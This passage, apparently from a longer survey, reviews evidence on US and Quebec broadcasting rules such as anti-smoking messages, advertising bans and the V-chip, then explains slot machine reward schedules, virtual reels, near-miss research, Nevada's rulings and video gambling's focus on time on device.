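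Accreditation was also voluntary. In the mid-2000s Nielsen introduced people meters in several large cities before the council had accredited them, and some broadcasters complained that the new samples undercounted their viewers. The council's director testified at a 2005 U.S. Senate hearing on a bill that would have made accreditation compulsory, but Congress did not pass it. Even that dispute was about whether the ratings were accurate. Harris had seen why few people in the business would question relying on ratings at all. In a remark that gave Buzzard's *Chains of Gold* (1990) its title, Harris said that broadcasters found their link to the ratings "more comfortable than freedom would be".

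### Anti-smoking messages and the advertising ban

The best American evidence of a broadcasting rule changing people's behaviour comes from an unplanned use of the Fairness Doctrine. This 1949 FCC policy required a station that aired one side of a controversial public issue to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to reply, free if necessary. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, asked a New York station for time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station refused, so he complained to the FCC, which decided in 1967 that cigarette advertising was controversial enough to require a reply. Broadcasters objected that the ruling interfered with their speech and made them give away time they could have sold, but they lost in court.

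The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) reports that broadcasters usually aired one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements, and that the free airtime was worth nearly $200 million. It cites an estimate that the messages reduced smoking by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while the industry's advertising increased it by 95.

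The first of those numbers is probably too precise. Americans smoked around 4,000 cigarettes per adult per year, so 531 is about 13%, but the actual decline was smaller. According to the Cato Institute, consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, or about 8% in total. The larger estimate therefore depends on a guess that smoking would otherwise have risen. The decline did speed up when the messages began. The same source gives an average fall of 1.6% a year from 1964 to 1970, which implies a little under 1% a year before 1968.

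The acceleration might instead have been a delayed response to a 1964 report on smoking and disease by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, since people do not quit smoking as soon as they learn it is harmful. The economists Ippolito, Murphy and Sant attributed the whole apparent effect of the messages to this delay. A later review, *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, says that the studies of cigarette counter-advertising all found it effective, which overstates how settled the literature was.

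National totals cannot separate these explanations very well, because everyone in the country received the report and the messages in the same order. In *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981) used a health survey that interviewed young people aged 12 to 17 between 1966 and 1970, without their parents in the room. About a third of the 5,308 they analysed were interviewed before the messages began. After allowing for cigarette prices, family background and other differences, they found that the share who smoked was 3.0 percentage points lower once the messages were on the air, a large effect given that 14.6% had smoked before. The effect was 5.2 points in the first year and between 2 and 3 points in the next two, which suggests that the shock wore off. The messages had little or no effect on the average number of cigarettes smoked.

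The survey also recorded how much television each teenager watched. Each extra hour of viewing went with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance of smoking before the messages and a 0.3-point higher chance during them. It is hard to see why this relationship would weaken so much if teenagers had merely been reacting slowly to the Surgeon General. The evidence still isn't as good as an experiment. The sample represented the country over the whole period but not in each year, so the young people interviewed before and after differed partly in where they lived, and the controls may not have removed all of that difference.

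Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television, starting January 2, 1971. With no commercials to answer, stations no longer had to air anti-smoking messages, and the number of these messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level. Many of the remaining messages aired when few young people were watching.

The ban succeeded in removing all cigarette commercials from the air. But according to the National Cancer Institute, cigarette consumption began to rise again, and the industry moved its advertising money to billboards, magazines and sponsored sports events, where television cameras still showed its logos. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that total advertising spending dropped sharply after the ban and then passed its old level within five years.

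Economists disagree about whether the ban did harm. Two of the earlier studies concluded that it may have raised consumption by removing the messages. Teenage smoking rose by 0.4 points between 1970 and 1974, but cigarettes also became about 6% cheaper relative to other goods, which by Lewit and colleagues' estimates would have added a full point. Their figures therefore implied that the ban slightly reduced teenage smoking, by roughly 0.6 points. They judged the ban to be no better or worse a policy than the messages. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, although it had intensified competition between the companies before the ban.

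If that is right, the companies had been spending heavily to take smokers from each other, and a ban on all of them saved each one the expense of keeping up. It would also explain why they resisted so little. The legal challenge came from broadcasters, who were losing a major advertiser. In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), the court found it rational for Congress to ban cigarette advertising on the air while allowing it in print, because the most persuasive advertising was on radio and television. Judge Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that the Fairness Doctrine had produced a real debate about smoking, which the cigarette companies were losing, and that Congress had ended it.

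The anti-smoking messages seem to have worked better than most user tools. They were frequent, they appeared alongside the advertisements they countered, and viewers could not switch them off without also switching off the programme. Even so, their effect was about twice as large in the first year as in the second and third years.

### The family viewing hour

In 1974 members of Congress pressed the FCC to act on sex and violence on television. The FCC could not dictate programme content, so its chairman, Richard Wiley, held private meetings with the heads of the three networks. The networks agreed to keep unsuitable entertainment out of the first hour of the evening schedule. In 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters extended the restriction to the hour before and wrote it into its code for stations. CBS moved the comedy *All in the Family*, which had been the country's most popular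 programme, from eight o'clock to nine.

Writers and producers sued, arguing that the policy restricted what they could write and cost them money, since an early slot was valuable and a series confined to later hours had fewer buyers. In November 1976 a federal judge, Warren Ferguson, ruled in their favour. He held that the government could not use threats to obtain a restriction it had no power to order directly. The FCC had also skipped the public notice and comment that a formal rule requires. The networks could still choose the same schedule independently, but they could not let the regulator or an industry code decide for them. In 1979 an appeals court set the ruling aside because the complaint should have gone to the FCC first, but by then the policy had lost its force.

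The policy had moved programmes to other hours without changing which ones attracted an audience. The communication researcher George Gerbner, who counted violent acts in samples of programmes each year, found less violence in the family hours in autumn 1975 but more later in the evening. In 1976 violence rose throughout the schedule, including the family hours. Many children were still watching after nine, so the rearrangement probably did little to protect them even in its first year.

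### Children's programmes and the minutes around them

Action for Children's Television, a campaign group founded by parents in Massachusetts, asked the FCC in 1970 to remove advertising from children's programmes and require stations to show 14 hours of them a week. The FCC refused to ban the advertising because it accepted the broadcasters' argument that nothing else would pay for the programmes. In a 1974 policy statement, it asked stations to provide a reasonable amount of educational material for children and endorsed an industry limit on commercials, which was to reach 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

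Five years later, an FCC task force found that stations had generally kept to the advertising limits but had not met the request for educational programmes. This is not surprising, because a 9.5-minute limit is easy to check, while "a reasonable amount" let each station decide how much was enough. A station that took the request seriously would also lose money to one that did not, because an educational programme for six-year-olds excludes most of the audience that a cartoon can attract.

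In 1984 the FCC dropped both parts of the policy. It argued that competition, including from cable and public television, would serve children better than regulation. By one count that circulated in Congress, the three networks together broadcast about 11 hours of educational children's programmes a week in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. Some of that decline came before 1984, as stations could see that the FCC was moving toward deregulation. Toy companies meanwhile financed dozens of cartoon series about their own products. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the FCC had failed to justify abandoning the advertising limits, given its earlier view that ordinary market forces did not work for children.

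The Children's Television Act of 1990 restored limits on advertising during children's programs, allowing 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekend limit was looser than the industry's own limit in the 1970s. President George H. W. Bush, who thought the act's programming requirements conflicted with the First Amendment, let it become law without signing it.

The limits mostly worked, in that stations took them seriously. About a quarter of stations renewing their licences in the late 1990s admitted exceeding the limits at some point, but a single half-hour over the limit in several years was enough to put a station in that group. The limits also covered cable, so children's channels had less room to avoid them. In 2004 Viacom agreed to pay $1 million over roughly 600 violations on its cable channel Nickelodeon, and Disney paid $500,000 over violations on ABC Family.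 There is much less evidence on whether fewer commercials left children better off.

The act also required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs. It set no number of hours, and some stations listed *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family in the future, as educational. In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline under which a station could expect routine approval if it broadcast three hours a week of regularly scheduled educational programmes between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Broadcasters complained that the government was now measuring the content of speech, and that such programmes lost money.

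Nearly all stations complied, but a 2008 study for the advocacy group Children Now found that 59% offered only the three-hour minimum. Three-quarters put all of it on weekends. The researchers rated 13% of the programmes as highly educational and 23% as minimally so, with the rest in between. In the most blatant case, the Spanish-language network Univision agreed to a $24 million settlement in 2007 because its stations had counted a soap opera about identical twins towards their three hours.

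The guideline raised the amount of programming that stations called educational, and some of it was good. But stations had an incentive to air the cheapest programs that qualified, and children could watch Nickelodeon instead, which had no quota. The FCC never asked commercial stations to test whether children learned anything, as the makers of *Sesame Street* had done, so a station could have its license renewed even if no child had learned from its programs.

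### The V-chip

In 1996 Congress took another approach to violence. It required manufacturers to build a blocking device, the V-chip, into all new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more, and the requirement took full effect in 2000. Broadcasters labelled their programmes by age and content, and parents could set the V-chip to block programmes with certain labels. Because each household decided what to block, this largely avoided the free-speech problem that had ended the family viewing hour. The labels were voluntary, and NBC at first refused to use the ones that described content.

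Manufacturers complied, but few parents used the chip. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, 7% of all parents had used it in 2001, 15% in 2004 and 16% in 2007. Many parents whose television had the chip did not know it was there.

Lack of awareness only partly explains why few parents used the V-chip. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gave 110 families a television with a V-chip and followed them for about a year. Most never programmed it, and only nine families were using it at the end. The menus were difficult, which a better design could have fixed, but some parents also preferred to supervise viewing themselves or did not think their children needed the chip. The chip could also block only what broadcasters had labelled, and a 1998 Kaiser study found that 79% of programmes containing violence did not carry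 the violence label.

Most parents who used the V-chip told Kaiser that they found it very useful. But it could not protect children whose parents were busy, unconcerned or unaware of it, and those children may have needed the protection most.

### Quebec's ban on advertising to children

Quebec went further than any American regulator by banning commercial advertising directed at children under 13, a ban in force since 1980. The toy company Irwin Toy challenged the law as a violation of freedom of expression, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban 3–2 in 1989. The majority accepted that young children cannot judge advertising the way adults can.

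Dhar and Baylis (2011), in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, estimated how Quebec's ban affected families' spending. The ban reached French-speaking children much more than English-speaking children, because French speakers mostly watched channels from Quebec, while English speakers watched many channels from Ontario and the United States, which still carried the advertisements. Households without children had little reason to respond to the ban. They therefore compared households with and without children, French and English speakers, and Quebec with Ontario, using Canadian surveys of food spending from 1984 to 1992.

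The method is called a triple difference. Suppose that having children raises the chance of buying fast food in a given week by 2 percentage points among French speakers in Quebec and by 7 points among English speakers there. The 5-point gap might be due to the ban, or French-speaking parents might cook more for their children. If the same comparison in Ontario gives a gap of 1 point, the remaining 4 points are the estimated effect of the ban.

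Dhar and Baylis found that the ban made affected households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week, but had little effect on how much they spent when they did buy. They estimated the total reduction in spending at $88 million a year. This is unusually good evidence that a broadcasting rule changed behaviour in the home, but all the surveys came after 1980, so the study compared groups rather than behaviour before and after the ban. If restaurant chains had opened fewer branches in French-speaking neighbourhoods, for instance, lower purchases there could be wrongly attributed to the advertising ban. The study also measured spending, which is only indirect evidence about children's health.

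Later findings on what children saw are more mixed. In *Broadcast Television Is Not Dead*, Potvin Kent, Soares Guimaraes and colleagues (2023) counted the food and drink advertisements that children aged 2 to 11 saw in 2019, using devices that recorded their viewing. In Ontario the industry regulates itself.

| Food advertisements seen per child in 2019 | Toronto | Montreal, English | Montreal, French |
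|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each station appealing to children or teenagers | 84 | 85 | 44 |
| Total on the ten stations children watched most | 1,486 | 1,368 | 1,620 |

French-speaking children saw about half as many advertisements on each children's station, and those advertisements used fewer techniques such as cartoon characters. But across their ten most-watched stations, they saw more advertisements than the other two groups because they also watched general channels with their families. Quebec usually allows hamburger advertisements in adult programmes, even when many children are watching. In all three markets, more than 90% of the products advertised were unhealthy by the Canadian health department's proposed standard. The French-speaking sample had only 92 children, so small differences between markets may not be meaningful.

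Children's exposure to food advertising on television has since fallen, though the law had little to do with it. *Children's measured exposure to food and beverage advertising on television* found that the average Montreal child saw 226 food advertisements in May 2011 and 107 in May 2019, even though stations broadcast 11% more of them. The likely reason is that children were watching less television, and some of the advertising probably moved to other screens as they did.

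### Which rules worked

Quebec's ban and the anti-smoking messages had the best results. Both changed what was shown on television without requiring parents to act, and both directly concerned products people bought. The limits on advertising minutes also reached every viewer and were easy to check, but nobody showed that they reduced harm. Broadcasters were allowed to decide what counted as educational, and they met that requirement with little effort. Most parents did not use the device that another rule relied on them to operate.

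A precise rule that applied to everyone was still not enough. The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising was such a rule, and the industry advertised on billboards instead. The measurable effect of Quebec's ban was among families whose children had few other channels in their own language, and Dhar and Baylis thought such bans would work best where media markets do not overlap. With so few cases, and only two or three of them studied carefully, this is only a plausible pattern. All of these rules also left the ratings in place, so they are not evidence of what broadcasters would have made if advertisers had paid them for something other than the size and type of their audience.

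## Reward schedules and slot machine mathematics, 1950s to 1980s

A slot machine holds attention by paying out money at unpredictable moments. In the 1950s psychologists studied how animals respond to unpredictable rewards, and their results became a standard explanation of why people keep playing. In the 1980s manufacturers gained a way to set a machine's odds separately from the reels the player could see.

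### Rewards after an unpredictable number of tries

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported how animals, mostly pigeons, worked for food under different schedules. A hungry pigeon pecked at a disc, and the schedule determined which pecks produced food. A pen moved up slightly with each peck while paper rolled beneath it at constant speed, so a steep line meant fast pecking and a flat line meant the bird had stopped.

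On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon might get food after every 50th peck. Pigeons pause after each reward and then peck quickly until the next. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of pecks needed for a reward varies unpredictably around a fixed average. The pauses mostly disappear, and the pigeons peck fast and steadily.

The speed comes from tying food to pecks rather than time, since a bird that pecks twice as fast eats twice as often. If food becomes available only after some minutes, extra pecks gain very little and pigeons peck more slowly. The steadiness comes from unpredictability. Just after a reward on the fixed schedule is a good time to rest because the next 49 pecks cannot produce food, whereas on the variable schedule the next peck might.

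Experimenters then stop the food, a procedure called extinction, and measure how long the animal keeps trying. Animals that got food for every peck usually give up sooner than animals that got it only sometimes. One plausible reason is that the change is harder to notice for animals fed only sometimes, since a bird used to 100 failures in a row learns nothing from the first one.

A slot machine uses a random-ratio schedule, on which every play has the same chance of winning whatever happened before. A variable-ratio schedule differs slightly because it works from a predetermined set of rewarded and unrewarded tries, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and requires a bird to peck that many times for each reward. The bird needs five pecks on average, and if it has failed eight times,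 it is certain to succeed on the ninth. If each peck instead has an independent one-in-five chance, 13% of runs last longer than nine pecks, and the tenth peck still has a one-in-five chance. A gambler who thinks a slot machine is "due" after a long losing run is therefore wrong, but would be right if the machine used a variable-ratio schedule.

The belief was more reasonable in Britain. Harrigan and Dixon (2009) explain in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play* that British machines used a compensator, which tracked how much a machine had paid out and adjusted the selection of wins to keep the total near a set level. North American machines had no such device. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) now forbids machines from changing how they work based on the share of stakes they have actually kept.

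### From pigeons to gamblers

Skinner had already applied these ideas to gambling in 1953, and thought that "the long-term net gain or loss is almost irrelevant" to the power of such a schedule. In experiments, people do stop responding once rewards end, although Harrigan and Dixon go further than Skinner and describe random-ratio schedules as impervious to extinction.

Pisklak and colleagues had 296 psychology students play a simple computer game. Each play cost 5 cents and had a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents, so the students gained 3 cents a play on average. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. By then, 40% of the students had cashed out, even though the game had been profitable on average. Many of the others played more than 100 more times and lost some of their winnings.

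Once the wins stopped, students in an earlier experiment by Kassinove and Schare made only about 6 to 10 more plays on average, while pigeons on a version of Pisklak and colleagues' game pecked roughly 570 to 780 times. But the researchers kept the pigeons at 80% of their normal weight, whereas the students could earn at most $9.50 and were free to leave and do something else.

The general effect carries over. Occasional wins can keep people playing through long losing runs, though how long they continue seems to depend heavily on how much they want the reward. None of the students risked their own money, so they are a poor guide to regular gamblers.

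The schedule also cannot explain why some people gamble to excess while others on the same machine do not. Harrigan and Dixon point to a second kind of learning. Winning is exciting, and after enough wins the lights and the machine itself may produce excitement before play begins. Occasional players have had less time to learn this response.

### The virtual reel

A mechanical slot machine with three reels, each equally likely to stop at any of 22 positions, has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible results. A jackpot that needs one particular symbol on every reel therefore comes up at least once in 10,648 spins on average, which limits the prize the casino can offer. A jackpot of 1,000 times the stake would cost the casino 9.4% of all money staked, and one of 50,000 times would cost 470%. Manufacturers could lengthen the odds by adding reels or stops, but players saw the larger machines and thought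 their chances were worse.

Inge Telnaes (1984) patented a way around this limit in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*. Software stores a numbered list of stops that is longer than the physical reel. The industry calls this list a virtual reel. On each spin, the software picks a random number from the list for each reel, looks up the physical stop it stands for, and brakes the reel there. Several numbers can stand for the same physical stop, so a designer can make a symbol more or less common without altering the reel. In one of Telnaes's examples, cherries occupy 2 of the 22 physical stops (9.1%) but only 3 of the 44 virtual ones (6.8%).

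Telnaes stated the commercial purpose openly in his patent, writing that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the legal limits.

In an illustrative example, each of three reels has 22 physical stops, including one jackpot symbol with a blank on either side. The player wins the jackpot if that symbol lands on the payline, the line across the middle of the window, on all three reels. In the first version, every physical stop is equally likely. In the second, software picks from 64 virtual stops, one of which stands for the jackpot symbol and five for each blank beside it.

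| | 22 equally likely stops | 64 weighted virtual stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, per reel | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below it, per reel | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Jackpot | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Two jackpot symbols on the payline and the third just off it | 1 in 1,775 | 1 in 8,738 |
| Near misses of that kind for each jackpot | 6 | 30 |
| Three jackpot symbols somewhere in the window | 1 in 394 | 1 in 197 |

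The weighting makes the jackpot about 25 times rarer, but three jackpot symbols appear in the window twice as often. At ten spins a minute, the player would see all three together in the window about every 20 minutes and win the jackpot once every 437 hours on average.

Real machines resemble this example. On the first reel of Double Diamond Deluxe, which Harrigan and Dixon examined, the top symbol has one of the 72 virtual stops and the blanks on either side have five each. The industry calls this clustering, and designers can use a virtual reel without it. If the designer gave each neighbouring blank one virtual stop and spread the others around the rest of the reel, the jackpot would be just as rare, but the symbol would appear beside the payline on only 3.1% of spins.

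Manufacturers defended the virtual reel as a way to offer larger jackpots. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, looked at the design documents for seven games and found that the four with a stated jackpot all paid 1,000 credits or less for a one-coin bet, a prize that ordinary reels could have supported. One of these games had jackpot odds of 1 in 262,144, so a 1,000-credit prize used only 0.4% of stakes. The designer can return the difference in smaller prizes, so such a game isn't necessarily worse value. But the modest jackpots suggest that manufacturers also had other reasons to use the patented reel.

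### Return to player, hit frequency and volatility

Manufacturers set out the mathematics of each game in a document called a PAR sheet. Researchers had little access to these until Harrigan and Dixon used Ontario's freedom of information law to get 23 of them, covering four games made by IGT. The sheet for Double Diamond Deluxe shows how the main quantities work for a bet of three 25-cent credits.

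The game has 72 × 72 × 72 = 373,248 equally likely results, and 319,928 of them pay nothing. Its hit frequency, the share of spins that pay anything, is 14.3%, or about one spin in seven. Any given 20 spins in a row have a 4.6% chance of containing no win, so losing streaks of that length are not unusual.

Return to player is the average share of stakes that the machine pays back, and the remainder is the house edge. A designer calculates the return by multiplying each prize by its probability, adding the results and dividing by the stake. On this machine the return is 92.6%, so a player loses about 5.6 cents per 75-cent spin on average. The 2,500-credit jackpot comes up once in 46,656 spins and contributes less than 2 percentage points to the return. Prizes of five or ten times the stake make up more than half of the money paid out.

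Volatility describes how far actual results spread around that average. On this game, the standard deviation of a single spin is 6.35 times the stake. Multiplying that by 1.65 gives a volatility index of 10.5. Dividing the index by the square root of the number of spins gives a range that should contain 90% of results.

| Spins | Share of stakes paid back, 90% range |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% to 126% |
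| 10,000 | 82% to 103% |
| 100,000 | 89% to 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.5% to 93.6% |

The range for 1,000 spins is approximate, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the prizes are very uneven. Still, someone who makes 1,000 spins in an hour and 40 minutes stakes $750 and loses $56 on average, but could easily finish $150 ahead. The casino's overall result is very close to the average because it combines many machines over many months.

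The return to player can also vary without changing much that the player notices. Ontario had approved eight versions of another game, *The Phantom of the Opera*, with returns from 98% down to 85%. The house edge was 7.5 times as large on the worst version as on the best, but the hit frequency fell only from 13.6% to 11.7%. At 75 cents a spin, $100 would last about 6,700 spins on average on the best version and 890 on the worst.

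Harrigan and Dixon think that experienced players might learn to tell such versions apart. They cite a laboratory study by Haw in which 80% of the participants who tried two machines for 40 spins each then chose the one with the higher return. Players seem unlikely to manage this on a real machine. Given the published volatility of the best and worst *Phantom* versions, a player would need about 47,000 spins, or 78 hours, on each before the 95% margin of error on the difference in return shrank to the 13-point gap between them. Forty spins could reveal a difference only if Haw's machines paid out much more evenly than the *Phantom* versions or differed much more in return.

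Skinner's remark about net losses therefore looks reasonable for games like these, though for a slightly different reason. Players may well care how much they lose in the long run, but they can learn very little about it from the machine. On Double Diamond Deluxe, every prize was at least twice the stake, so any win left the player ahead on that spin. Later video machines also presented payouts smaller than the stake as wins.

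### Whether near misses prolong play

A near miss is a losing result displayed to look close to a win. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing. If three bars win the jackpot, two bars become rewarding through their association with it, and this reward costs the machine's owner nothing.

There is a good theoretical reason to doubt that near misses on slot machines are rewarding. A basketball player who nearly scores learns something about how to throw the next ball, but a near miss on a slot machine contains no information about the next spin. Later research on animals found that a signal does not become rewarding just by appearing alongside a reward, and current theories require the signal to predict the reward.

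Kassinove and Schare's 2001 experiment is among the most cited in favour of Skinner's idea. Participants played a simulated four-reel machine for money, with a 15%, 30% or 45% chance of a near miss, depending on their group. After 50 plays, both wins and near misses stopped, and participants could continue for as long as they liked. The 30% group made 10.3 further plays on average, compared with 5.9 in the 15% group and 6.7 in the 45% group. Writers on gambling still repeat the conclusion that a 30% rate keeps people playing longest, for example in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*.

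Pisklak and colleagues find two weaknesses in this result. The standard deviation in the 30% group was 11.5 plays, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can make fewer than zero plays, a few very persistent people may have pulled the average up. The part of the experiment that measured persistence also had no near misses, so it is puzzling that near misses would have rewarded anyone for continuing.

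Côté and colleagues avoided the second problem in 2003 by continuing to show near misses to one group after the wins stopped. That group played significantly longer than a group that saw only ordinary losses. But in the first part of the experiment, each of the nine wins had come directly after one of the 12 near misses, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play. Participants may have learned this pattern, which would not hold on a casino machine.

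In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) measured people's feelings and brain activity during a simplified slot machine task. Participants found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but near misses made them want to play more, though only when they had arranged the gamble themselves. Near misses also activated some of the brain areas that responded to winning money. This is good evidence that a near miss feels different from an ordinary loss. Pisklak and colleagues object that studies of this kind did not test whether near misses changed how much people gambled.

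Studies that did measure play have had mixed results, and many found no effect from near misses. Reid tried twice to repeat a positive result from 1967 and found no significant effect either time. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, and the rate of near misses affected persistence in only one, where a rate of 66% was most effective. Harrigan replies that their participants played for points instead of money and, in two of the experiments, won 40% of the time, far more often than on a slot machine. Sundali and colleagues avoided these problems by using records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino. They found no sign that near misses increased the number of bets or the time spent playing, though the sample was small.

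In Pisklak and colleagues' own experiments, three circles lit up one after another like the reels of a slot machine, and three red circles meant a win. In a near miss, the first two were red. In the comparison pattern, the last two were red, so the first circle showed that the player had lost. After a training period, the researchers replaced every win with one pattern or the other. Pigeons pecked 613 times on average with near misses and 784 times with the comparison pattern. In a second version, which used blue circles in place of unlit ones, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 178 students who reached this stage of the computer game also showed no significant difference.

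These experiments do not rule out an effect. Each comparison used only eight pigeons, and the results of the second were consistent with anything from 67 fewer pecks to 277 more.

A third experiment raises doubts about the whole method. One coloured circle always came just before food, and the pigeons pecked at it eagerly although pecking gained them nothing. But after the food stopped, they did not keep working longer when they saw this circle on 80% of tries than when they saw it on 20%. If this kind of test cannot detect the influence of a signal that did predict food, it is hard to interpret either Kassinove and Schare's positive finding or the lack of an effect in Pisklak and colleagues' first two experiments.

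Near misses probably make some people want another try, but nobody has reliably shown that they make people play longer. Both could be true if, as Pisklak and colleagues suggest, near misses mainly affect which machine people choose or how much they bet. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, reports that people prefer machines with more near misses when the chance of winning is the same, while pigeons tend to avoid them. Such a preference would be enough reason for casinos to favour machines with near misses, even if people played no longer in each session.

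### What Nevada allowed and what it barred

Manufacturers thought near misses would sell long before anyone had tested them properly. Harrigan quotes from the transcript of a 1983 Nevada State Gaming Control Board hearing on the virtual reel. A company called Elsinore had been trying out 44 nickel machines with 88 virtual stops per reel at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Colin Foster, of the rival firm Casino Electronics, had seen one with a $2,500 jackpot, assumed somebody had made a mistake, and told his mother-in-law to play it. He said at the hearing that he thought they were owed their money back.

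Bally and IGT both saw problems with the machines but were unwilling to leave them to competitors. The head of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that the machines would visually mislead players, but added that Bally would design its own if the Board approved them. IGT's lawyer, Ray Pike, was worried about jackpot symbols appearing beside the payline more often than they should, which he called false advertising. He also said that IGT would certainly want to do it if the Board allowed it, because it would be a competitive advantage.

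The Board approved the virtual reel unanimously after hearing that Elsinore's machines did not show jackpot symbols disproportionately often beside the payline. One member argued that video machines already in casinos gave players a more misleading picture. But the Board did not prohibit this practice, known as clustering, and by the end of the decade North American manufacturers acknowledged using it. IGT later acquired Telnaes's patent from Bally and licensed it to others.

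The dispute that followed concerned a different technique, used by the Japanese manufacturer Universal. Its machines first determined whether a spin had won or lost. If it had lost, the software then chose from a table of losing displays, often picking one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. This did not change the odds of winning, but the symbols no longer showed what the random draw had produced.

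The Nevada Gaming Commission, which makes the final decisions, ruled against Universal by four votes to one. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, the company had until the end of 1989 to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines. Casinos could legally keep using unaltered machines in the meantime.

Everyone at the hearing agreed that almost all slot machines misled players to some degree. Pike said that IGT used "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline but had not "toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, saw no real difference between the two and accused IGT of using the issue against a foreign competitor.

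The distinction did rest on a principle. Ed Allen, who ran the state's testing laboratory, said that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting the symbols that land on the payline. This is possible on weighted reels, because a jackpot symbol with one of 64 virtual stops lands there once in 64 spins on average, and the player can multiply the figures for the three reels. On Universal's machines, the same count would have given the wrong odds. Even on a weighted reel, though, a player would need about 6,000 spins, or ten hours of play, to estimate the symbol's frequency to within a fifth, and anyone who only looked at the reel would assume the chance was 1 in 22.

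Officials said they wanted to maintain public confidence in slot machine gambling. They were not trying to shorten play, and if near misses affect persistence as little as Pisklak and colleagues suspect, the ruling probably did not shorten it.

Nevada then rewrote its regulations to ban any "variable secondary decision" that affects the result shown to the player. Harrigan found that the new regulations did not mention virtual reels or clustering. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* treat the step that converts random numbers into symbols as part of the random selection. A manufacturer could therefore still show a jackpot symbol beside the payline ten times as often as on it, as long as the software chose each stop at random.

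## Video gambling machines and time on device, 1990s to 2010s

Until the mid-1980s, slot machines were a sideline in American casinos. They stood in hallways and near lifts, often without stools, and occupied the companions of card and dice players. By the late 1990s, slot machines earned twice as much as all table games combined. Video screens had replaced many of the mechanical reels by then, and designers had begun to focus on how long people played rather than on the hope of a jackpot.

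### From the jackpot to continuous play

The industry calls the new target "time on device," meaning how long a player stays at a machine. Schüll heard the term from a panel of industry representatives while researching *Addiction by Design*. Her research lasted from 1992 to 2007 and included an 18-month stay in Las Vegas. She interviewed designers, executives and gamblers, and met most of the gamblers through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic for problem gamblers.

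A change in customers helps explain the change in target. The share of Las Vegas residents who named machines as their favourite form of gambling rose from 30% in 1984 to 78% in 1994. A tourist who gambles once a year may be happy to risk everything on a big prize, but someone who plays several times a week on a limited budget has more reason to want a machine that takes the money gradually.

The heaviest players described a trance they called the zone, in which they lost track of time, money and their own bodies. Winning could interrupt it. In Schüll's *Digital Gambling* (2005), a player named Sharon said she would rather "spend two hours losing a jackpot" than cash it out, because collecting the money meant stopping.

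Designers learned what hardcore players wanted partly by getting it wrong. Gardner Grout of the manufacturer Silicon Gaming began an interview with Schüll by saying the company wanted to make the most entertaining slot machines. By the end, Grout had concluded that hardcore players did not want entertainment and that bonuses interrupted them. The company had put a lot of work into prize animations, then shortened them for people who just wanted to keep playing. Its video poker game also dealt cards faster to faster players, and at high enough speeds skipped the animation.

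Some Australian machines had an AutoPlay button that let the game run by itself. North American machines had no such button, but a Silicon Gaming employee said players in South Carolina got the same result by jamming a toothpick into the play button. It seems unlikely that anyone planning an exciting game would have come up with automatic play. Designers developed it by watching what regular players did and removing whatever slowed them down.

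### What each feature changed

Leslie Cummings, an industry analyst, wrote in 1997 that technology could make players more "productive", by which she meant they would bet faster, for longer or with more money. Most of the new features had at least one of these effects.

Buttons made play faster. By Cummings's figures, players make about 300 bets an hour with a handle and can make 600 with a button. Schüll found that experienced video poker players reached 900. *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of her book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the manufacturer Bally aimed for 3.5 seconds a game, or just over 1,000 games an hour.

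Banknote acceptors removed the pauses when players fed in coins, dropped them or waited for them to register. They also turned cash into credits, and players could bet their winnings again without holding them. A player named Julie told Schüll that a $20 bill had no value once it was in the machine and was "like a token".

Multi-line betting raised the amount bet on each spin. A traditional machine has one payline, while a video machine may offer 9, 20 or more that zigzag across the screen, each with its own bet. Five nickels on each of nine lines comes to $2.25 a spin on a game the casino advertises as a nickel game. Players do not have to use all the lines, but many do. *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) cites interviews with 180 Australian players, many of whom said they usually put the smallest bet on the largest number of lines.

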